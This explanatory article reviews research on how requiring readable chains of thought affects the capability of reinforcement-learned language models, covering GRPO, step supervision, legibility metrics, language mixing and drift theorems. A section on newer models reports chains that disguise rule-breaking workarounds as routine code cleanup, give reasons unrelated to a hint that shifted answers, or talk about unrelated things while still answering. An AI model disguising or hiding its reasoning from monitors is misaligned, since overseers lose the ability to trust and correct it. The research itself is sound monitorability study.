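# What readable reasoning costs: measured capability losses in reinforcement-learned language models

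## Outcome rewards, step supervision and what "readable" means

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Such models do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate work before answering. Researchers call this intermediate text the chain of thought, and in models built for reasoning it can run to thousands of tokens. Because it consists of ordinary words, people also read it to find mistakes or signs that a model is misbehaving.

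Developers strengthen this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The score often depends only on the final answer. Models trained this way have sometimes begun to write reasoning text that mixes languages or is hard for people to follow. Researchers who made the text readable again have measured capability losses ranging from undetectable to about 20 percentage points.

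The size of that loss matters for step supervision, an alternative training method that rewards each reasoning step and therefore needs steps that someone can follow. The method would sacrifice little capability if the loss is small, but if it is large, requiring steps that people can follow would limit what models can discover.

### One training update

*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In RLVR, a program checks the model's answer, and the model receives a fixed reward if the answer is right and zero otherwise. The program compares a mathematics answer with a known one, and it checks code by running it against tests.

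A common way of turning these rewards into learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model known for mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, and describes the procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model writes 16 separate chains, each ending in an answer. The program scores all 16. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each chain's reward and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread:

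advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in that chain, and a negative one lowers it. If two of the 16 chains are right, each right chain has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4, so each rare success affects the model more than each failure. If all 16 chains are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or about 5.3 million chains. Accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

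The reward does not depend on the text between the question and the answer, so a textbook derivation and a jumble of two languages earn the same reward if they end in the same number. DeepSeek added a second reward for placing the reasoning between a pair of tags, but it depends only on the tags, not on the text inside them. The company deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore.

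The training objective also includes a penalty that applies to the text itself, for moving away from the token probabilities of a reference copy of the model. This penalty was weak for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so slow change over the whole run went largely unpenalised.

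### Grading the answer and grading the steps

GRPO with an outcome reward gives every step in a chain the same advantage, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, so it cannot credit a good step in a bad chain or penalize a bad step in a good one. Step supervision, also called process supervision, is meant to address this. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) define outcome-based methods as those that supervise the final result and process-based methods as those that supervise each step of the reasoning. The grader may be a person or a process reward model, a second model trained to score individual steps.

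A chain of reasoning can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by dividing the top and bottom by 16, or by striking out the 6 in each number. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the second method as an example of unsound work that reaches the right number by coincidence. Striking out the 5s in 15/54 also gives 1/4, but the correct value is 5/18.

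Suppose the model samples both of these chains and two others that go wrong at the first step and give wrong answers. Every chain has two steps. The outcome reward is 1 for a right answer. The step grader gives a step 1 if everything up to and including it is correct, and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* has one rule for computing advantages from outcome rewards and another for computing them from step scores. Under the step rule, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones.

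| Step | Advantage from outcome reward | Advantage from step supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chain: divide top and bottom by 16 | +1.0 | +3.5 |
| Sound chain: that gives 1/4 | +1.0 | +1.7 |
| Flawed chain: cancel the two 6s | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Flawed chain: that gives 1/4 | +1.0 | −0.6 |

Outcome training strengthens the cancelling trick just as much as the sound method. Step supervision weakens both the trick and the closing line, which is true but depends on a false step. Uesato and colleagues likewise had annotators mark the first major mistake in a solution, and counted that step and every later one as incorrect.

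Larger models make errors of this kind too. Mang and colleagues gathered 32 mathematics questions on which a small model, trained with outcome rewards, had reached the right answer only by unsound reasoning. On those questions they found the same fault in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini, both OpenAI models of 2025. They chose the questions to provoke the error, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that on questions a model persistently failed to learn, even its correct answers tended to come with poor reasoning, which stayed poor as training went on.

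Grading steps takes more work than grading answers. Uesato and colleagues had no program that could reliably judge intermediate steps, even in grade-school word problems, so they used human annotators. They discarded about a fifth of the data because the annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 labelled solutions.

### Four properties that go by the name "readable"

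Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) observe in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* that earlier research defines legibility inconsistently. The term has been used for at least four properties, and a reasoning chain can have one without the others.

The easiest sense of "readable" to measure is whether the chain stays in one language. DeepSeek later trained for this with a language-consistency reward, the fraction of words in the chain that are in the target language. A 400-word chain with 40 Chinese words scores 0.9 when the target is English. Computing the reward doesn't require understanding the mathematics, so fluent English nonsense scores 1, the maximum.

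Measuring how fluently a chain reads to a human requires a judge. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) have a language model score chains from 0 to 4 on whether the person who asked the question could follow the text unaided. Correctness does not affect the score, and a confused chain full of dead ends can still earn a 4. A chain wholly in a language other than the prompt's gets 0, and a mixture gets 2, even if a bilingual reader would follow it easily. *CLORE* (2026) measures much the same property by having three judge models estimate what percentage of a chain is meaningless, garbled or irrelevant, under instructions to ignore whether the answer is right.

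A chain may also be checkable by a weaker reader. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a strong model, the prover, to write solutions and a smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. They call the prover legible to the verifier when the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects incorrect ones written to fool it. They call the accuracy a model loses in becoming checkable a legibility tax. A solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, so a verifier that rejected the digit-cancelling chain would be counted as mistaken. Roytburg and colleagues measure usefulness to a weaker reader more directly. They show a small model longer and longer portions of a strong model's chain and record how often the small model then reaches the right answer.

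A capable judge can find a model's chain of thought easy to follow even when a model of one to four billion parameters gets comparatively little out of it. Emmons and colleagues' judge gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 99.7% of the maximum legibility score. Among the twelve models that Roytburg and colleagues compared, it was the most accurate but ranked eleventh for how much its chains helped the small models. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used different sets of questions, and a low rank does not necessarily mean a low score.

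The remaining property is that a grader accepts each step as correct. Uesato and colleagues measure its absence as trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Trace error depends a good deal on the grader. For one of their outcome-trained models it averaged 12.1%, but it was 4.6% if two raters had to agree on the error and 19.6% if one rater was enough. The digit-cancelling chain fails this test even though it is fluent and in one language. A valid derivation that switches between English and Chinese would pass if the grader reads both.

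Step supervision needs this last property and a grader that can judge the steps. It does not strictly need a single language or good prose. The drop in score caused by a rule about language may therefore overstate what a model would lose under step supervision, or may not measure that loss at all.

### Readable text and the actual route to the answer

A chain could have all four properties and still not match the process that produced the model's answer. Researchers call this match faithfulness. Emmons and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from legibility and do not try to measure it, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) explain in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that a mismatch is unsurprising because training shapes the chain to help produce a high-reward output, and whatever a reader can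 learn from it is a by-product.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's final answer. They restarted the model many times from successive points in its own chain and counted how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, adding a sentence that proposed rechecking the problem setup left the count unchanged. Adding a later sentence questioning the coordinates of one point raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The two sentences are equally easy to read and almost identical in tone, and their wording doesn't show which one affected the answer. Du and colleagues also trained models to identify the influential steps from the text. These models did reasonably well on chains that ended in a wrong answer but poorly on chains that ended in a right one.

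Mang and colleagues tested the same question by making the model answer with no reasoning text. Where its reasoning had jumped to the right result without a derivation, the right answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83% of problems, against 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed reasoning. Sixty-four candidates is a generous allowance, but the difference suggests that when the model skipped the derivation, it often had the answer from a source other than its written reasoning. Mang and colleagues think the most likely source is memorised training data.

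A chain of thought can also leave out reasoning. The Stack reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra produces empty or nearly empty chains more often, a change that accompanies its ability to do tasks without first putting them into words. Emmons and colleagues use a separate score, coverage, for whether the chain contains all the reasoning a reader would need.

### Three ways to state a cost

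Suppose outcome training raises a model's score on a mathematics test from 70% to 80%, but the same training with a readability requirement raises it only to 75%. The requirement lowers the final score by 5 percentage points, equivalent to one and a half problems on a 30-problem exam such as one year's AIME.

The loss looks much worse as a share of what training gained. Unconstrained training gained 10 points and the readable version gained 5 fewer, so 50% of the gain was lost. If the model had started at 20%, the gain would have been 60 points, and the same 5-point loss would have been 8% of it. This measure is useful for judging whether readable training still works, but it becomes erratic when the gain is small, and it can make slight changes look big. Anwar and colleagues use a similar ratio when they report recovering 56.3% of the readability and completeness that a model had lost when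 trained to write shorter chains. The whole loss was 0.31 on their scale of 0 to 4, so they recovered about 0.18.

In the 2022 essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes measuring the loss by how much extra computation a model needs, when it is in use, to recover the lost score. If the readable model has to attempt every question twice and keep the better answer to get from 75% to 80%, the tax is 100%. The tax depends on how much the score rises with added computation. If each doubling of computation adds 10 points, regaining 5 takes about 41% more. If a doubling adds only 2.5 points, it takes four times the original amount, a tax of 300%.

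Leike prefers this measure because it can be converted into money. He argues that in a competitive market even a 10% tax might drive customers to a rival, while a tenfold cost could be acceptable for AI systems doing alignment research. The tax can be negative, since some training meant to make models safer has raised their benchmark scores.

The three measures need different data. Calculating the loss in points requires two scores, and calculating the share of gain also requires the starting model's score. Measuring the extra computation requires a curve of score against computation, which means rerunning the readable model with several different amounts of computation.

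## What the reasoning of outcome-trained models looks like

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, most of it Chinese and English. Developers usually train such a model to imitate worked answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage, so outcome rewards shaped R1-Zero's reasoning with unusually little interference. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with a single attempt at each problem. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

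The chains grew longer throughout training and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* includes part of a chain in which an intermediate version of the model works on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" before going back over the derivation. The phrasing is odd, but anyone who knows the algebra can follow the reasoning.

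DeepSeek nevertheless lists two faults in R1-Zero's chains, poor readability and occasional language mixing, and suggests that the bilingual training data might have caused the mixing. DeepSeek clearly thought these faults worth fixing, but the main text gives no count of mixed chains and no explanation of what else made the reasoning hard to read.

As a remedy, DeepSeek trained another model, DeepSeek-R1, also from V3-Base. It first learned to imitate thousands of conversational reasoning chains, and then received the language-consistency reward during reinforcement learning. Later stages added reward models for helpfulness and safety, along with more imitation. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but the safety model scored the chain too. R1's reasoning text was therefore shaped by more than outcome rewards.

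R1 scored higher than R1-Zero by 1.9 percentage points on AIME 2024 and by 15.9 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It scored lower by 4.3 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 9.3 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad. These differences don't measure the effect of readable reasoning on capability, because R1 had different data and several more stages of training, any of which could have raised or lowered its scores.

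### Counting language switches

Language mixing can be counted. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave ten models the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH500 test, in both English and Chinese. A program removed formulas, variable names and terms such as "sin" from each response, then recorded a switch each time the text changed between Chinese and English. An English word in the middle of a Chinese sentence therefore counts as two switches.

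The models came from two families, and Li and colleagues compared versions from different stages of training. These are the main results for Chinese prompts:

| Model | Training after text prediction | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
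| QwQ-32B-Preview | Includes outcome rewards | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Includes outcome rewards | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Imitation and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome rewards | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome and language rewards, imitation | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 0.6% of English prompts, and R1-Zero and R1 switched on none. Li and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base but excluded its results because it tended to ramble about irrelevant things without stopping.

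The pattern in the Qwen family fits the idea that outcome rewards encourage language mixing. Imitation and human feedback reduced mixing, probably because people write and prefer answers in one language. The models trained with outcome rewards mixed far more. But the two QwQ models differ greatly in how much they mix, and Li and colleagues can only guess that the newer one had an added language constraint. They call their claim about outcome rewards preliminary because the models they compared also differ in other stages of training.

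The DeepSeek models fit this pattern less well. R1-Zero, which had the purest outcome training, switched languages on only slightly more problems than DeepSeek-V3 and on fewer than R1, which DeepSeek had specifically rewarded for staying in one language. DeepSeek's description suggests that R1-Zero would switch more often than R1.

Li and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy may come from greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. DeepSeek instead sampled during training, choosing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. For example, if a model wrote 2,000 tokens with a 0.1% chance of changing language at each one, sampling would produce at least one switch in about 86% of chains, while greedy decoding would produce none, because the other language is never the most likely choice.

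Greedy decoding could explain why R1-Zero mixed languages so little in the test, but it doesn't by itself explain why R1 mixed them more, since Li and colleagues decoded both models that way. R1's switches would have to be mostly high-probability ones, which is possible if they are fixed patterns. In QwQ-32B-Preview, Li and colleagues found English phrases such as "Final Answer" closing otherwise Chinese solutions, and they suspect the model may have learned these by imitation. R1's training included imitation stages, unlike R1-Zero's.

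The other columns of the table also make the reversal less stark. Dividing the switches by the share of problems affected gives about 16 switches per mixed chain for R1 and about two for R1-Zero. Yet the share of text outside Chinese was more than twice as large for R1-Zero. R1-Zero apparently changed language rarely and stayed in the new language for a while, whereas R1 inserted isolated words and phrases. A reader who knows only Chinese might well find R1-Zero's mixing worse.

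Another result suggests that sampling matters. Li and colleagues tested checkpoints of a small model (1.5 billion parameters) during training with outcome rewards, using English problems, on which the larger models had hardly mixed at all. The share of mixed responses rose from 25% at the start to 73% after 800 steps and 100% after 1,800. The analysis compared several responses to the same question, which requires sampling because greedy decoding would give the same response every time. At four of the five checkpoints that had both mixed and unmixed responses, the mixed ones earned higher average rewards, and Li and colleagues offer this as the reason mixing spread.

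The small model's results come closest in their work to showing that outcome training causes mixing, because the starting model and the training method stay the same throughout. But the sample appears to be small, since every percentage is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests about 64 responses per checkpoint. The share of mixed responses also fell from 66% to 58% between steps 400 and 600 before rising again.

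A bilingual reader could easily follow much of the language mixing. QwQ-32B-Preview most often switched languages for a short phrase that is more exact or compact in the other language. In one Chinese solution, it wrote the English word "undefined" for division by zero. One Chinese equivalent can also mean "meaningless", and the other can suggest "not yet defined". The model also used English for technical names such as "Pythagorean identity". Although it mixed languages heavily, more than 95% of the tokens in its responses to Chinese prompts counted as Chinese.

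In the most disruptive kind of switch, the model changed language completely after getting stuck. Li and colleagues observed this mostly on harder problems, which the model often still failed to solve. They also found that switches became slightly more frequent, per token, as chains grew longer. They interpret switching as a strategy for difficult problems, but the same pattern would appear if difficulty made the model's writing less stable. Counting natural switches cannot show which explanation is right, so Li and colleagues also ran tests in which they prevented switching.

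### Gibberish and the choice of host

Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reports text much harder to read than mixed languages. One of its examples from R1 begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts tot tern a" and soon reaches a boxed answer. If outcome training naturally led to such text, requiring readable steps would rule out much of what R1 does. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, tested whether the gibberish came from the model at all.

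R1's weights are public, so many companies can run the model on their own servers. Jose had used it through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to these hosts, and a company called Targon had handled the requests. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 usually wrote fluent, intelligible chains of thought, but badly configured hosts sometimes made it produce "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words. This could appear in the final answer as well as in the reasoning, which is a reason to suspect the server.

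The test reused Jose's code and changed only the host. R1 answered 100 GPQA Diamond questions three times each, with the multiple-choice options removed to make the questions harder. GPT-4o then scored each chain of thought for illegibility.

| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Chains scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
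| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No chain from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 drew complaints about ordinary faults of technical writing, such as repetitive explanations and confusing chemical notation. Both hosts appear to have run R1 with its weights rounded to the same 8-bit format, so rounding is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

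The accuracy figures indicate which host was running the model properly. The host that produced gibberish scored worse, which is evidence against the gibberish being an efficient private shorthand. The rise of 3.9 percentage points in correct answers is weak evidence on its own, because it is roughly one standard error with about 300 responses per host. The fall of 11.5 points in incorrect answers is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

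A more dramatic comparison in the post probably overstates the difference between the hosts. On the questions where Targon's chains were least legible, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, against 48% of Novita's. But nostalgebraist selected those questions from Targon's run, in which illegible chains and wrong answers tended to occur together, so some of the gap would probably appear even if both hosts were equally good.

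The choice of Novita also followed a first attempt that sent some requests to Microsoft's Azure. Those responses often had no final answer, apparently because the model ran out of tokens while still reasoning. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so there was no official version to compare with.

Replying under the post, Jose called the argument "pretty convincing" and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results. He said he should have tested R1's capabilities on several hosts to find out which ran it correctly. He had also heard from others that the grader gave inflated scores to chains that were legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

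Jose still objected that illegible reasoning might help a model reach the answer, even if more legible reasoning would help it more. He pointed to an experiment in his paper with 100 samples for each of 100 questions. Legibility and correctness had very little correlation overall, although on many individual questions the more legible chains did noticeably better or worse. nostalgebraist replied that the intended comparison was with what the model could achieve if its reasoning had to be legible, for instance by discarding illegible chains and sampling again.

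The relevant test of whether requiring readable text reduces capability is nostalgebraist's comparison of garbled with readable reasoning. A garbled passage may be better than no reasoning, but requiring readable text doesn't lower performance if the model can do equally well with readable reasoning. The re-run suggests that R1 can do at least as well on these questions. But it covered only R1, which DeepSeek had already trained towards readable text, so it doesn't address DeepSeek's complaints about R1-Zero.

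The dispute also matters for the switching counts, because Li and colleagues queried all their DeepSeek models through OpenRouter too. They ran the Qwen models on their own hardware. A faulty host could have distorted the comparison between R1-Zero and R1, and nobody appears to have repeated those counts on another host.

### How much a chain helps a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues studied readability in 84,396 reasoning chains, one from each of twelve openly available models on each of 7,033 problems in mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic. They measured how much a chain helps a weaker model, which they call "transfer utility".

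The researchers kept only problems that all the strong models had answered correctly, and split each reasoning chain into sentences. They showed the weak model three more sentences at a time, and after each addition it had up to 1,024 tokens to continue from there and give an answer. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-1B (about one billion).

To compare chains of different lengths, they divided each into 50 equal parts and averaged the weak model's accuracy over the parts. If the weak model fails until it has seen 60% of a chain and succeeds from then on, the chain scores 21/50, or 0.42. If it succeeds from the 20% mark, the score is 0.82. A model's transfer utility is the average over its chains and over the two weak models.

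A chain could score well just by stating the answer early. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by recalculating the scores from only the openings that came before the answer first appeared. The new ranking of models mostly agreed with the original, with an average correlation of 0.84. Rankings from the two weak models agreed with each other even more closely.

More accurate models tended to have lower transfer utility. The correlation was −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for chain length. GPT-OSS-120B fits this pattern, with an accuracy of 81% but a low rank for transfer. So does Nvidia's OpenReasoning-32B, which ranked second for transfer with an accuracy of only 58%. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 ranked first and third for transfer despite tying for the third-highest accuracy, at 70%.

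This relationship is less certain than it appears. Roytburg and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to −0.36, which is far too narrow to reflect the uncertainty from having only twelve models. Their published overall rankings, which give each model one position, yield a correlation of only about −0.17. Excluding the two GPT-OSS models changes it to about +0.27, so the negative sign in those rankings depends on models from one developer, OpenAI.

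Measuring how much capability a model loses to a readability requirement means comparing the same model trained with and without one. Even a strong and stable correlation across the twelve models would not measure this loss, because they differ in size, training data and developer, and some learned their reasoning by imitating other models. Suppose the developer of the best model also trains it to be brief, to save money. Its chains will then help weak models less, and the correlation will be negative, even if fuller chains would not have lowered its score. Alternatively, the best-funded developers' models might lose a lot of capability from being trained to write readable chains and still score highest, which would make the correlation positive.

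A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a capability loss, so a value of −0.39 is compatible with a loss of half a point or 20 points. Roytburg and colleagues caution against treating their correlations as causal. They leave open whether the trade-off is inevitable or arises because nobody has trained these models to be useful to weaker ones.

Two of their other results bear more directly on step supervision. They asked weak models to judge whether whole chains were right or wrong, and scored the judges separately on each model's chains. The F1 score they used runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of wrong chains caught with the share of flagged chains that were actually wrong. On mathematics problems that most of the models had failed, Phi-3-Mini scored 0.85 on chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.47 on those from GPT-OSS-120B. Chains with higher transfer utility were generally easier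 to judge in mathematics. In graduate-level science, this advantage disappeared after controlling for chain length, probably because the weak judges didn't know enough science to spot the errors.

They also scored correct solutions with a process reward model, whose scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility. Training on these scores would therefore give a model little direct incentive to write steps that help a weaker reader. It might also give little incentive to avoid such steps, in which case whatever makes chains less useful to weak models would continue as before.

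### What developers report about newer models

OpenAI's recent models are instead hard to read because they write very little of their reasoning down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that Astra's chains of thought were generally shorter and less informative than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that some were empty.

OpenAI measured the effect by having another model read the chains and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had changed Astra's answer. For most chain lengths, the reading model did worse with Astra's chains than with Sol's. In several tests the gap mostly closed when the chains were equally long, which suggests that the main problem was missing text. The gap remained in two tests. In one, on health questions, the hint shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the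 hint.

OpenAI describes the wording itself as less legible in only a few places. On programming tasks that required breaking a rule, Sol tended to write openly that it was getting around the constraint, while Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code cleanup. Astra's text is still fluent English, so a language-consistency test would not detect the change.

The system card also includes short reasoning chains from three successive models, each answering a physics question while instructed to alternate capital and lowercase letters. GPT-5.5 Thinking writes "We need answer multiple choice. Need follow weird instruction", which omits small words but is still easy to understand. GPT-5.6 Sol uses a formula instead of sentences, 20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2. Astra writes a compact derivation in correctly alternating letters. All three answer correctly. The strange instruction makes these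 chains poor samples of everyday reasoning, but Sol's formula is a good example of text that a physicist would find nearly complete but almost no one else could follow.

Models that reveal less of their reasoning may produce stranger text. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 typically starts reasoning about a hard science question in odd but legible prose, then soon lapses into phrases like "vantage parted illusions". nostalgebraist distinguishes this from R1's jumbled tokens and does not attribute it to the host. The post gives no counts, so it shows only that faulty hosting may not explain every report of strange reasoning.

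Developers say they want to keep reasoning text useful for oversight. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, says that preserving the ability to monitor chains of thought is a core goal of the company's research. The system card adds that OpenAI will not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is well aligned. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found its new models clearer communicators than earlier versions, but this finding is about their communication in general, not their chains of thought.

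Astra and Sol differ in many ways besides how much they write, so Astra's shorter chains don't show that making reasoning readable reduces capability. The shorter chains do make step supervision harder, because there is nothing to grade when a model writes no steps. Requiring Astra to write out its steps might reduce its accuracy only slightly, since it could still solve the problem as before and add an explanation. But that explanation would be a poor guide to how it found the answer.

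Astra is also much better than its predecessors at following instructions about its reasoning text. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it did so 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required that reasoning. It didn't need to do this on easier questions. When asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told to think about anything else, Astra wrote about a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug in its chain and still gave the right answer.

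## Why outcome training lets reasoning text drift

Before reasoning models, language models learned their wording almost entirely from people, who wrote the training data or rated the output. Outcome rewards add a large amount of training that doesn't depend on human writing or ratings. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this training "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if developers greatly increase it.

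Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned the suggestion into three theorems and tested part of it on small models. They conclude that odd language appears when a model learns new tasks, and that developers can't limit it without also limiting performance. If so, keeping reasoning readable would unavoidably reduce performance somewhat. The theorem behind the second conclusion is sound, but it isn't about whether people can read the reasoning.

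### Measuring distance from human language

Sullivan and Koller define language drift using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares P(t), the probability that people write a text t, with π(t), the probability that the model writes it:

D(P ‖ π) = sum over all texts t of P(t) × ln(P(t) / π(t))

The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is zero only if the model writes every text exactly as often as people do.

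Suppose people end a derivation with "so" half the time and "hence" half the time. A model that writes "so" 90% of the time and "hence" 10% has a divergence of 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. If the model never writes "hence", the divergence is infinite, even though its text is still readable. A model that writes a nonsense word half the time, and otherwise splits evenly between "so" and "hence", has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The measure therefore penalises a model much more for dropping things people write than for adding things they would not.

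Language drift, LD(π), applies this to whole responses and averages over questions:

LD(π) = average over questions x of D(P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x))

In this formula, z is the chain of thought and y is the final answer. Nobody can calculate the human distribution, so Sullivan and Koller treat it as an unknown but fixed point. They also assume that people and models give every possible response a probability above zero.

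### What each kind of training permits

For outcome rewards, Sullivan and Koller prove that drift has no upper limit:

sup LD(π) = ∞ under RLVR

Here "sup" is the least upper bound over the final models of all possible training runs, where a training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. The proof constructs an extreme run. For each question, this run shifts the model's probability towards a response that consists of the chain people are least likely to write, followed by the right answer. The expected reward never falls, but the drift grows without limit.

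The theorem shows what the reward allows, but not what GRPO would do, because the proof ignores how the algorithm samples and updates. It also leaves out penalties for moving away from a reference model, such as DeepSeek's.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce worked solutions, does have a finite limit:

sup LD(π) ≤ γ < ∞ under supervised fine-tuning

The worked solutions include reasoning, so a model that almost never wrote such reasoning would do worse on the training objective. But the limit on drift, γ, can be enormous. By the formula in the proof, γ is at least about a million nats if people are a million times more likely to write some solution than the dataset is to contain it. By comparison, a model that picked 256 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would drift by less than 3,000 nats.

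Sullivan and Koller accept that a given fine-tuning run may drift further than a given RLVR run, and experiments on a related question suggest this could be common. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with each method, without penalizing drift. For the same progress on the new task, fine-tuning substantially lowered scores on unrelated tests, while reinforcement learning left them nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning also moved models further from their starting point in KL divergence.

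Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training text comes from. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses that the model already writes, while a fine-tuning dataset can train it to produce text it would rarely have written. *Sparse but Critical* likewise reports that RLVR changes only a small fraction of a model's token distributions. Both results suggest that RLVR changes a model's text much less than the reward would allow, although neither is about readability.

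### Capping drift caps the reward

The remaining theorem bears most directly on the readability cost. For every cap ε on drift, there is some looser cap δ that allows a higher reward:

best reward with LD ≤ δ > best reward with LD ≤ ε

The reward is the model's expected rate of correct answers. A perfect model never gives a wrong answer, but people sometimes do, so the perfect model's drift is infinite. Mixing a little of the perfect model into the best model under any finite cap on drift produces a model that scores higher. This mixture must exceed the cap, because otherwise the original would not have been the best model under it.

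That argument never uses the chain of thought. Suppose people always reason soundly about a certain question but slip 10% of the time when writing down the final answer. A model writes exactly the same chains in the same proportions, but slips less often. If it answers correctly with probability q, its drift is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / q) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / (1 − q))

| Correct answers | Drift as Sullivan and Koller define it (nats) | KL divergence in the opposite direction (nats) |
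|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 99.99% | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.11 |

Raising the model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.22 nats of drift, even if its reasoning text doesn't change. A cap on drift could therefore limit the score of a model whose reasoning is identical to people's.

The last column swaps P and π, so the average runs over what the model writes. This version penalises nonsense heavily and omissions only lightly. The perfect model is then only −ln 0.9, or about 0.105 nats, from people. A cap at that level would allow a perfect score, which no looser cap could improve on, so the theorem would fail.

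Shenfeld and colleagues use this opposite direction to prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges on whichever perfect model is closest to the starting one. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also describes reinforcement learning as minimising the divergence in this direction. Sullivan and Koller's choice of the human-first order has a precedent, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that the same order, with the starting model in place of people, better predicted how much a model forgets. But the advantage was small, and forgetting old skills is different from writing text that people can't follow.

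Sullivan and Koller anticipate the objection that all the drift might be in the answers, and reply that this would still be language drift. Their example is a task that people usually fail. If a model kept writing people's mistaken chains but followed them with correct answers, they argue, those chains would no longer mean what they used to. This describes such a model fairly, and grading its steps would be of little use. But the reply doesn't cover the slips, where the chain already supported the right answer.

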